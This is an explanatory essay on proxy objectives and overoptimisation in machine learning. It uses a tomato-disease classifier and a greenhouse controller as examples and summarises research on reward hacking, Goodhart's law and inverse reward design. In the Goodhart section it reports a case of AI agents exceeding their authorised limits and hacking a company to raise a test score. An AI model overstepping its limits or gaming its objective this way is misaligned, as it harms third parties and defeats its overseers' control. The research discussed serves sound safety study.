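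The rise from 12.9 to 39.6, which they also present as a partial recovery across regions, did not come from a test on an unfamiliar region, because the model that scored 39.6 had trained on some of PlantDoc's own photos. A model trained on PlantDoc alone scored 58.1. Adding more than 100,000 photos from elsewhere was thus associated with a lower score, perhaps because PlantDoc made up only about 1.5% of the pool and the pooled model had more diseases to choose between. For the tomato contractor, a couple of thousand photos from the grower's own greenhouses might be more useful than a huge collection from other farms.

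The 6.3 in the AgriPath results exaggerates the problem for a different reason. Some combinations of crop and disease have photos from only one setting, so a model trained on laboratory photos could not learn the diseases that appear only in field photos. Mooraj and colleagues also reported results for 12 combinations that both settings covered about equally, using models trained on both. The three types of model scored between 79 and 82 on field photos, 11 to 15 points lower than on laboratory photos. This gap is a more useful estimate of how much harder field photos are, but it is rough because each combination had no more than 23 field photos in the test.

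Models that combine vision with language performed somewhat better. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is small by current standards, scored 24.6 in the field after training on laboratory images and 78.4 after training on images from both settings. Because such models write their answers as text, they can also name plants that do not exist, such as "icelandic raspberry", or return nothing. This happened in only 0.2% of cases after training on both settings.

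Even the best AgriPath field scores come from test photos in the same collections as the training photos, so scores could be lower on a new farm. Arima, Kagiwada and Iyatomi (2025), in *DDD*, argue that research on plant diagnosis has often overestimated accuracy by drawing training and test photos from the same place. They used 244,063 photos of cucumber, tomato, aubergine and strawberry plants from 27 agricultural experiment stations in Japan, and kept the training and test locations separate. The contractor could do the same on a small scale by training on photos from two of the grower's greenhouses and testing on a third.

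Arima and colleagues also tried to predict which diseases a model would confuse at a new location. They used a second network to measure how closely each disease in the new photos resembled each disease in the training photos, then compared these resemblances with the diagnostic model's mistakes. For aubergines, the two patterns had a similarity of 0.544 (where 1 is a perfect match) when the second network had learned only from general photos, and 0.909 after further training on cucumbers. The method needs labelled photos from the new location, so a contractor who can use it could also measure accuracy there directly. It might still help the contractor decide which diseases need more varied photos.

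*A Data-Centric Review of Plant Disease Datasets* (Hilal, Sofi and Goel, 2026) attributes the limited use of plant disease recognition systems on real farms largely to researchers' dependence on laboratory photos. Better photos would fix part of this problem, but a client can also reject an accurate app because it doesn't provide the information they need.

### Weeds, diseases and treatments

Whether a plant is a weed depends on what the grower means to grow in that field. If she plants tomatoes where she grew potatoes last year, some potatoes left in the soil will sprout, and she will want them gone, although they look exactly like last year's crop. If the contractor trains a model on photos labelled "crop" and "weed", the model learns what other growers wanted in other fields.

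A better plan is for the model to name the species and for the grower to keep a list of the species she wants. When she changes crops, she can update the list, and the contractor does not have to retrain the model. She can also keep wildflowers that another grower would spray.

The name of a disease does not determine what to do about it either. Mooraj and colleagues show a potato leaf for which one model gave late blight a probability of 45% and early blight 42%. They point out that the two diseases need different interventions, so a grower would still not know how to treat the plant. Confusing the two tomato viruses in PlantVillage, however, would not matter to a grower who would pull up a plant with either one. The F1 score penalises both confusions in the same way.

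The contractor could score the model on treatments instead. He would ask the grower how she would treat each disease, group the diseases she would treat the same way, and count only the mistakes that lead to the wrong treatment. This could raise or lower the model's score without changing the model. He should still keep the original disease labels, because a new treatment might require the grower to tell apart diseases he had grouped together.

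The decision to treat a crop for insects often depends on how many there are. *Image classification and object detection in agriculture*, a post by a researcher who led a team from three American universities, explains that computer vision researchers are not always interested in what agricultural experts need. Experts use an action threshold, the level of infestation at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If a model mistakes harmless insects for pests, the count goes up and the grower may spray unnecessarily, which costs money and can kill insects that help the crop.

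According to the post, the standard method is still to have people walk the fields and count insects, and the best vision models were still poorly suited to counting pests at a distance. The team narrowed a public collection of 95,399 species to the 2,526 that specialists had reported as the most important to agriculture. A grower would probably choose a much shorter list and might care more about the price of a spray than about the exact species.

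### When to spray

Suppose the app estimates the probability p that a plot is diseased. Spraying the plot costs 20 and fully prevents a loss of 200. If the grower doesn't spray, her expected loss is 200p. Spraying is therefore worthwhile when

200p > 20, or p > 0.10

A plot that is probably healthy can still be worth spraying, because the spray costs so little compared with the crop.

Later the grower mentions a buyer who pays 100 less for the produce of a sprayed plot. Spraying now costs her 120 in total, so it is worthwhile only when 200p > 120, or p > 0.60. The table shows the effect on three plots.

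| Probability of disease | Expected loss without spraying | Cost of spraying | Cost of spraying with the buyer's deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.30 | 60 | 20 | 120 |
| 0.80 | 160 | 20 | 120 |

She should now leave the middle plot alone. If the contractor doesn't hear about the buyer and keeps the old threshold, she will pay 120 to avoid an expected loss of 60. Nothing is wrong with the model, which gives the same probabilities as before. A held-out test could not reveal the mistake, because the buyer's deduction is not in the photos.

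In general, the threshold is the full cost of spraying divided by the loss that spraying prevents. If the spray saved only half of a diseased crop, the original threshold would be 20/100 = 0.20. The threshold also depends on whose losses are counted. If an untreated infection would cost the neighbour another 300, including that loss lowers the original threshold to 20/500 = 0.04 and the threshold with the buyer's deduction to 120/500 = 0.24. With the deduction and a probability of 0.30, the grower would save money by not spraying, at her neighbour's expense.

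If the farmer connects the app to an automatic sprayer, the contractor could let her set the threshold herself. With a "sensitivity" dial, she would have to find the right setting by trial and error, possibly over several harvests. It would be easier for her to enter the price of the spray, the value of the crop and any deduction the buyer makes, and have the software calculate the threshold. Including deductions on the form might also help the contractor learn about the buyer sooner.

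### Applying priorities during or after training

The contractor could instead weight the training loss to reflect the grower's priorities, like the earlier factor of ten for missed infections. At the original prices, leaving a diseased plot unsprayed costs her 200, while spraying it would have cost 20, so the mistake costs an extra 180. Spraying a healthy plot wastes 20. The first mistake is nine times as expensive, so he would multiply the loss on diseased plots by nine.

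If the true probability of disease is q and the model answers p, the average weighted loss is

−9q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when

p = 9q / (9q + 1 − q)

For q = 0.10, this gives p = 0.5. A model trained with the weight should therefore recommend spraying whenever its output is above 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.10 on an ordinary probability. With perfect learning, the two methods would give the same decisions.

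Real models learn imperfectly, and the choice of method can affect what they learn. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods for diagnosing chest X-rays and classifying everyday images. In each experiment, they made one class, such as pneumonia, 99 times as important as any other. They trained some models with that weight in the loss. They trained the others with the standard loss and applied the weight to the predictions afterwards, using a formula like the one above.

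The table gives averages over five training runs. The researchers measured the loss with the 99-to-1 weight for both methods, so they judged the weighted models on the quantity those models were trained to reduce. Lower losses and higher decision values are better.

| Class with extra weight | Loss, weighted in training | Loss, weighted afterwards | Decision value, weighted in training | Decision value, weighted afterwards |
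|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cat | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple tree | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weight afterwards gave a lower average loss every time. The decisions improved much less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two of the other conditions, because a better probability changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold from the old one.

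Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two effects of a loss function. It determines which answer the model should give, based on what it has learned, and how much the model gains by learning more. A heavy weight correctly sets which answer to give but can reduce the gain from learning more.

Suppose half the plots in a set are diseased, and a subtle sign in the leaves would divide the set into two equal groups, one 90% diseased and the other 10%. With the standard loss, a model that hasn't learned the sign should predict a 0.5 probability of disease for every plot. Learning the sign lets it predict 0.9 and 0.1, which lowers the average loss by about 0.37. With a weight of 99 on diseased plots, the best prediction is 0.99 before the model learns the sign, and 0.999 for one group and 0.92 for the other afterwards. If the weights are scaled so that predicting 0.5 everywhere gives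 the same average loss in both cases, learning the sign lowers the average loss by only about 0.017, less than a twentieth as much. Training works by reducing the loss, so it pushes the model much less strongly toward learning the sign. Autor and colleagues argue that multiplying all the weights by a constant would not help, because engineers would have to take correspondingly smaller training steps.

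This explanation is plausible, but the experiments do not show that it is correct. Under the theory, weighted training can work better in some cases, for example when the first stages of learning are very easy. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and the researchers used the test data to pick the best point in each training run, which probably makes both methods look a little better than they are. They also used far more extreme weights than the grower's nine to one, so her gain in accuracy might be smaller.

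The contractor has a stronger practical reason to apply her priorities after training. When she mentions the buyer, he only has to change 0.10 to 0.60. If he had trained with the weight of nine, he would have to retrain the model or work backwards from its distorted predictions. But he must remember to adjust the predictions, because Autor and colleagues found that without this adjustment, models trained with the standard loss did worse than weighted ones.

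### When the probability is wrong

A threshold of 0.10 helps the grower only if about 10% of the plots to which the model assigns a probability of 0.10 are diseased. Changing the threshold cannot correct a model that learned from the wrong labels.

The student labelled leaves by their visible spots, so the model estimates the probability that he would have called a plant sick. Suppose it gives 100 plots without spots a probability of 0.01 each, but 15 of them are infected. The app tells the grower to spray none of them, so at the original prices she would lose 15 × 200 = 3,000, while spraying all 100 would cost 2,000. She could lower the threshold below 0.01, but then she would spray nearly everything and would not need the app. The model cannot pick out the 15 infected plots, because the student labelled every leaf like theirs "healthy".

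Arima and colleagues used photos from specialists who grew plants, infected them with known pathogens and photographed them under strict disease control. The labels therefore did not depend on anyone recognising symptoms. A contractor with such labels could at least try to train a model to detect infections before they are obvious. But the specialists chose how many plants to infect, so the share of sick plants in their photos, as in the contractor's, may not match the share on a farm.

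The contractor can correct for this if he knows how common the disease is. Suppose half of the training plots were diseased, and the model gives a new plot a probability of 0.80, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 2% of the grower's plots are diseased, the starting odds are 1 to 49 instead of 1 to 1, and the corrected odds are 4 to 49, a probability of about 0.075. This is below even the original threshold of 0.10, so she should not spray. The correction assumes that diseased and healthy plots each look the same on her farm as in the training photos.

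The prevalence of the disease can change within weeks. Hilal and colleagues note that temperature, humidity and wet leaves affect how plant diseases develop, but most detection systems use only images. If a wet spell raised the share of diseased plots from 2% to 10%, the odds of disease given the same photo would be 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. The grower should then spray at the original prices, but she still shouldn't if she sells to the buyer who pays less for sprayed produce.

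No such correction is available when the photos themselves look different. A model trained only on photos of laboratory leaves can give wrong answers with high confidence in a greenhouse. Autor and colleagues do not analyze this problem. Noyan recommends collecting a separate set of photos that match the intended use and reporting the model's performance on those. For the grower, the contractor could select 100 plots to which the app assigns a probability of disease of about 0.30 and have a laboratory test each one. If about 30 are diseased, she can rely on her threshold for plots like these. If only 5 are, using that threshold would lead her to spray plots that are cheaper to leave alone.

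## Optimising an incomplete objective

The tomato app gives advice, and the grower decides what to do with it. Suppose she also buys a controller that automatically adjusts a greenhouse's water, feed and heat, and the contractor sets it to maximise the weight of fruit she picks. She also cares about flavour and about the well she shares with her neighbour, but the objective includes neither. The controller will keep adding water as long as this makes the tomatoes heavier, even though it also makes them blander and takes more from the well.

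At first she may be pleased, because the plants were a little dry. Overoptimisation begins when further gains in the proxy objective, here the weight, leave the client worse off. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) identifies when this is bound to happen. Hadfield-Menell had earlier co-written the argument that objectives are incomplete for the same reasons as contracts, and this paper examines the harm that the missing parts can cause.

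### The model

The model describes the world by L numbers, called attributes, each measuring something the client values. A state s = (s₁, …, s_L) gives the level of every attribute. The client's utility U(s) measures how good she finds the state, and it increases with each attribute.

She can't have everything, because resources are limited. A state is possible only if

C(s) ≤ 0

where the function C also goes up with every attribute. Each attribute i has a lower bound bᵢ, the worst level it can reach.

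The client gives an agent a proxy objective that depends on only J of the L attributes. The proxy goes up with each attribute it includes, so it never rewards anything she dislikes, and its only fault is that it omits the other attributes. The agent then changes the state gradually, staying within the resource limit, until the proxy is as close as possible to its highest value. If the proxy has no highest value, the agent keeps raising it indefinitely. The paper assumes nothing else about how the agent works.

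### Four attributes of a website

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and the space on the screen are limited, which the paper represents by requiring that the squares of the four attributes total at most 100:

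s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² ≤ 100

Revenue is easy to measure, but community well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers therefore use a proxy that adds up only the first two attributes, revenue and engagement. Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, and the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 6.78, 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
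| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.78, 6.78, 2, 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Because the attributes are squared, the higher an attribute already is, the more the others must fall to raise it further. In the first row, a small gain in revenue and engagement lowers diversity and well-being by less than a third of that gain, so the designers benefit. In the third row, the same gain lowers them by more than three times its size. Utility therefore rises from 17.6 to 20 and then falls to 14.1, although the proxy rises throughout.

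Most of the damage comes late in the optimisation. By the third row, utility has returned to its starting value, and raising the proxy by the last 0.6 points lowers utility by another 3.4. If the site had started at (5, 5, 5, 5), the best possible state, optimising the proxy would have lowered utility from the first step.

### Where the omitted attributes end up

Theorem 1 concerns the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If the agent's changes settle at some final state s*, then

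s*ₖ = bₖ for every omitted attribute k

In words, every omitted attribute ends at its lower bound.

The proof shows that the proxy can still be raised if any omitted attribute is above its lower bound. Suppose the website settled at (7, 7, 1, 1), where the squares total exactly 100. Lowering diversity from 1 to 0 frees one unit of the resource, which can raise revenue from 7 to √50 ≈ 7.07. The proxy rises from 14 to 14.07, so (7, 7, 1, 1) did not maximise it. The same exchange is possible for any omitted attribute above its lower bound, because lowering it always frees some of the resource.

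This need not hurt anyone. If the grower's well has a float switch that stops the pump while the neighbour still has enough water, the controller may draw the water down to the switch but no further. The harm depends on how bad the outcome is at the lower bound and how much the client loses before the system reaches it.

### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 covers both of these. The paper calls a problem "u-costly" if full optimisation of the proxy is guaranteed to bring utility down to u or below. (If the proxy keeps approaching its highest value without settling there, the guarantee is only that utility keeps returning to that level.) According to the theorem, two conditions are equivalent:

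1. For every number u, the set {s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u} is compact.
2. For every u, every continuous proxy that increases with each of its J < L attributes, and every attribute k it omits, there is a number B such that the problem is u-costly whenever bₖ < B.

The set in the first condition contains every feasible state that is at least as good as u. A compact set includes its edges and does not stretch to infinity. So the condition means, roughly, that a big enough change in any direction produces a state that is either infeasible or worse than u.

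Compactness guarantees that one of these acceptable states has the highest proxy score. From that state, the agent can make the exchange used for Theorem 1, lowering an omitted attribute a little and raising an included one. The new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so an agent that optimises fully leaves the acceptable set, and utility falls below u. The lower bound matters because the agent can make this exchange only if the omitted attribute can still fall.

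Without compactness, the guarantee fails. Suppose the only constraint were that the website's four attributes total at most 20, without squaring them. Giving up one point of diversity would then always allow one more point of revenue. The agent could push diversity to −1,000 and raise revenue to match, and the designers would lose nothing, because utility would still be 20. Overoptimisation requires the exchange to get worse as it goes on, either because the client values each further gain less or because each gain uses more of the resource.

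In the table above, the loss is bounded because diversity and well-being cannot fall below 0. Removing that floor would not make the loss unbounded. The square of a negative number is positive, so pushing diversity below 0 would use up the resource instead of freeing it, and the agent would stop at 0 anyway. The theorems require resource use to keep falling as an attribute falls.

One such cost is 2ˢ units for an attribute at level s. With 128 units available, the best state is again (5, 5, 5, 5), since 4 × 2⁵ = 128. The agent lowers diversity and well-being together and divides the freed units equally between revenue and engagement:

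| Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.00 | 20 |
| 0 | 11.95 | 12 |
| −10 | 12.00 | −8 |
| −100 | 12.00 | −188 |

The proxy can approach 12 but never reach it, and each cut in diversity and well-being brings it slightly closer. Cutting both from −10 to −100 adds less than 0.0001 to the proxy and lowers the designers' utility by 180 points. For any level of utility, however low, the agent will end up below it if the lower bound is low enough.

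### An image classifier and an agent that acts

The theorems assume that attributes compete for resources, that the proxy stays fixed, and that the agent optimises it to the limit. The greenhouse controller fits the first assumption well. Water, heat and money are limited, and whatever the controller uses to increase weight is unavailable for anything else. It may find some improvements that take nothing from other attributes, such as fixing a dripping valve, but after those, any further gain in weight has to make something else worse.

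The requirements on an image classifier conflict only sometimes. The contractor can reduce missed infections by accepting more false alarms, and he can increase accuracy by using a model too big for the phone. But a classifier that ignores the black cloth may score just as well as one that relies on it. In such cases, the omitted requirement goes unmet by accident, and training does not push it steadily towards its worst level.

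The classifier can also do less harm than the controller, which acts on the world directly and can empty the well. Training the classifier changes its parameters but doesn't affect the tomatoes. Unless the grower connects it to a sprayer, the worst it can do is misclassify every photo, and she can go back to inspecting the rows herself.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an agent would do no such harm if it could hold every omitted attribute at its starting level. Every gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, provided the proxy values the included attributes as the client does. They admit that this is difficult. The float switch works only because somebody thought of the well, whereas this agent would have to protect many things that nobody has told it about.

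People decide whether the proxy stays fixed. The contractor's loss function does not change during a training run, but he can write a different one after seeing the app fail in a greenhouse. A controller that runs unattended could optimise the same target for several seasons. The paper also finds that, under some further assumptions, a client who keeps updating the objective can benefit.

Classifier training does not usually run to its limit either. Engineers often stop it early because a model trained for too long memorises its photos. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out that this problem, called overfitting, is also a case of optimising a proxy too far. The proxy is the score on a finite set of examples, while the engineer wants a good score on new ones. The training loss keeps improving while the held-out loss gets worse, much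 as the website's proxy improves while its utility falls. A held-out test reveals this kind of overoptimisation, but it cannot reveal the problem with the cloth.

For an agent, the third assumption is largely about ability. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents with a fixed objective that scores outcomes in a complex environment. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe, while simple or even random behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and gives valuable results, just as the website's designers would do best to stop at (5, 5, 5, 5). Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective produced by today's industrial methods. They also note that most known cases of agents misbehaving because of a flawed objective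 were harmless and that people could typically correct the objective, whereas the proof assumes that it cannot be changed.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a case from July in which OpenAI agents went beyond their authorised limits to pursue a test score and hacked the company Hugging Face.

### Goodhart's law

Leaving out an attribute is only one way for a proxy to fail under pressure. The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four forms:

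- **Regressional:** The measure equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest scores also selects for lucky noise. If the grower's scale is unreliable, the plants with the heaviest readings are partly the ones it overweighed.
- **Extremal:** Optimisation leads to conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Longer answers to a question may be better up to a point, and then they are just long.
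- **Causal:** Somebody acts on the measure in a way that breaks its connection with the goal. A teacher who raises pupils' marks has not taught them anything.
- **Adversarial:** Another party with different goals exploits the measure. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

The forms differ in how much damage they do. Suppose the true weights of the grower's plants vary as much as the scale's errors do, and both follow a bell curve. A plant that reads 200 grams above average then has an expected true weight only 100 grams above average. She will be disappointed by the plant's true weight, but choosing the highest reading is still her best option. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form the easiest to beat, because she can correct for the noise with ordinary statistics. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate,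 because everything looks normal until the system changes scale.

Random error in a measure can make optimising it harmful if very large errors are common enough. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus a random error. Errors that follow a bell curve have only a weak effect. If very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the relationship can reverse, so that among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result.

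A measure can therefore be good on ordinary cases and still choose the wrong winner. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs from a language model:

| Output | How often the model produces it | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Second | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Third | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

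The worst output gets the highest proxy score. A test on a typical sample would still make the proxy look excellent, because its correlation with quality is about 0.88 across the model's ordinary outputs.

How much this matters depends on how hard somebody optimises. Suppose a developer has the model write several drafts and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. This is called best-of-n sampling, where n is the number of drafts. The averages work out as follows:

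| Drafts | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |

The proxy mostly helps to choose the first output over the second when there are only a few drafts. A hundred drafts will very probably include the third output at least once, and the proxy always selects it when it is there.

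### Measuring the curve

Gao and colleagues looked for the same rise and fall in real language models. Developers often train such models with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer they would prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy. Measuring the true preference throughout training would require many human judgments, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, on which they trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

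They then optimised against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores. To measure how far the answers had moved from those of the original model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models answer with identical probabilities. With d as its square root, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

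Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constant α describes how quickly optimisation raises the gold score at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors offset that gain as optimisation continues. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). At twice that distance it is back to its starting value, and beyond that the model scores worse than it did before optimisation.

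The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using at most 1,000 drafts per question, and its prediction held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so developers could optimise against them for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model five times larger did not overoptimise more, although the researchers compared only two sizes. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original answers worked no better than stopping early.

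Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of an extremal effect, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. They also compare the fall to the case of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, since a proxy that does not account for a relevant feature behaves like one that omits an attribute. The comparison is loose, though, since utility falls in the theorem because resources are scarce, whereas a reward model can simply be wrong about unfamiliar answers.

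Another limit that matters for clients is that the experiment treats the gold model as the truth, so the results leave out any difference between what people choose and what they really want. The language models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might not hold for systems that can.

Some newer training methods use people's choices directly, without a separate reward model, but they also overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also describes these methods, with GPT-4 as the judge of quality. A correction meant to stop the models from writing ever longer answers did not stop the overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

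### More data and harder optimisation

If more human judgments make a better proxy, a developer needs to know how much further they allow optimisation to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit. Suppose the true quality of possible answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a divergence budget K, which is the largest KL divergence from the original model that he allows. The average gain in true quality is then at most

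σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer learns nothing from them about any others. The developer can therefore do no better than find the best relevant answer among those 2M, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If every answer were relevant (p = 1), increasing the number of comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the limit by only 37%, from about 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

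The formula also shows that the budget K should grow in step with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling of the data justifies raising K by only about 0.7. A smaller budget wastes information, and a larger one risks optimising the proxy's mistakes.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and let each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers per question. The highest true gain grew roughly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for growth with √M and 57.1% for growth with M. Plain ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiments support slow growth much more firmly than they support the square root. The pattern remained when the researchers added enough noise to change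 about a third of the labels.

These are the best results that any stopping point could give, because the researchers found each peak using the gold model, which a client would not have. The researchers also selected or reweighted finished answers without retraining the language model, and no people judged the answers.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) checks a legal reasoning model against known correct answers instead of using an artificial judge. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step training run, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. That is only 14 fewer correct answers, but a comparison on 320 examples before and after the whole run leaves little doubt that accuracy fell. Training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The trained model's answers nevertheless looked more like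 a lawyer's work, because they were 86 words longer on average and had more citations and legal jargon.

The curve doesn't have to rise before it falls. A proxy that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount still ranks the answers perfectly, so nobody can overoptimise it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses this example to argue that what matters is whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects. It also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues, in which true quality could improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline first and improve later. The contractor therefore can't assume that mild optimisation is safe. He has to check the real goal at several points, for instance by having the grower taste the tomatoes every week.

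### Replacing the proxy during training

Developers can also collect fresh judgments during training and build a new reward model for the answers the system now gives. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If a developer divides the same total distance d into k equal stages and retrains the proxy for each, the final gold score rises by

βd ln k

Two stages add about 0.7βd and four add about 1.4βd, so each doubling of the number of stages adds about 0.7βd. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage, which Gao and colleagues did not test. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also describes retraining as a way to slow overoptimisation, with diminishing returns.

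New human judgments correct a proxy only for the qualities that people judge. If the grower rates each week's harvest only by weight, the controller's objective will still omit flavour, however often the contractor retrains the controller.

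## Guessing requirements the client did not state

The greenhouse controller would draw down the shared well because its objective covered only the weight of the fruit. A new picker given the same instruction would probably guess that the grower cares about the well too. Researchers have tried to give machines a similar ability. Some methods calculate which other objectives the client might have meant, and others use what a language model has learned about people's wishes.

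### The stated objective as evidence

Suppose the contractor also builds a robot cart that carries crates. He tests it in an empty yard and tells it to take the shortest route. In the greenhouse, a tray of seedlings is on the shortest route, and the cart drives over it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a system treat the stated objective as evidence about the true one, not as its definition. The paper assumes that designers tend to state objectives that work well in the situations they have in mind. The contractor was thinking of an empty yard, where the cart behaves the same whether or not its objective protects seedlings. The system therefore can't infer from his not mentioning seedlings whether they matter.

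Let M be the situations the designer had in mind, w a candidate for the true objective, and w̃ the objective he stated. V(w, w̃) is the average value, judged by w, of what the system would do in M if it pursued w̃. The probability that he would state w̃ is then

P(w̃ | w, M) = exp(βV(w, w̃)) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every objective he could have stated, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number β describes how reliable he is. At β = 0 he picks an objective at random, and at a high β he almost always picks one of the best. If P(w) is how probable w seemed beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

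P(w | w̃, M) ∝ P(w) exp(βV(w, w̃)) / Z(w)

In this example, the true objective is either "distance" or "seedlings", both equally probable beforehand, and β = 1. Under "distance", the only penalty is 1 for each metre. "Seedlings" adds a penalty of 6 for crushing a tray. The contractor could have stated either objective, and he stated "distance".

In the empty yard, the cart drives 5 metres whichever objective he states, so the value is −5 under both candidates. His statement has a probability of 0.5 under each candidate, so the probability that seedlings matter stays at 0.5.

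Now suppose there had been a tray on the direct route in the yard, and that going around it took 9 metres. With "distance" as its objective, the cart would have crushed the tray. With "seedlings", it would have gone around. If seedlings matter, these outcomes are worth −11 and −9, so the probability that he would state "distance" is

e⁻¹¹ / (e⁻¹¹ + e⁻⁹) ≈ 0.12

If only distance matters, the outcomes are worth −5 and −9, and the probability is 0.98. The probability that seedlings matter falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.98) ≈ 0.11. With β = 2, which assumes a more careful contractor, it falls below 0.02.

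Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand "some of the apples are red". Listeners infer that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

### Where the caution comes from

After the test in the empty yard, the cart arrives in the greenhouse with a probability of 0.5 for each candidate. Its two routes have these values:

| Route | If only distance matters | If seedlings matter | Average | Worst case |
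|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the tray, 5 metres | −5 | −11 | −8 | −11 |
| Around the tray, 9 metres | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A cart that maximises the average value across the candidate objectives still drives over the tray. Planning for the average is the same as planning with a single averaged objective, so uncertainty does not make the cart more careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the system choose the plan with the best worst case, which sends the cart around the tray. This rule does not change the cart's plan in the empty yard, where the candidates agree, and makes it cautious only where they disagree, which is mostly in situations the designer did not foresee.

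The rule also needs a common zero point for all candidates. Adding 10 to both values in the "seedlings" column does not change which route that candidate favours, but it changes the worst cases to −5 and −9, so the cart drives over the tray again. Of the several reference points the researchers compared, the system's typical behaviour in the training situations worked best.

"Inverse Reward Design" tests the method in a simulated grid world whose designer had thought of dirt, grass and a target, but not lava. A robot that inferred the objective and planned for the worst case avoided the lava much better than one that took the objective literally. In another version, two sensors agreed during training and disagreed afterwards, like the student's lesions and black cloth. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors detected. All the robots did much worse when a classifier first sorted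 each square into one of the known terrain types, partly because the classifier could mislabel lava as the target. The tomato app would have a similar problem with mite damage, since its only possible outputs are "sick" and "healthy".

### What the calculation takes for granted

The cart protects the seedlings only because "seedlings" was on its list of candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot be expected to work well unless the list includes something close to the true objective. The list doesn't have to name every danger, though. In their harder tests, nobody told the robot about lava, and the candidates were different weightings of 50 raw sensor readings. Lava produced unfamiliar readings, so the candidates scored it differently. But if the greenhouse controller has no sensor in the well, no weighting of its readings will protect the water.

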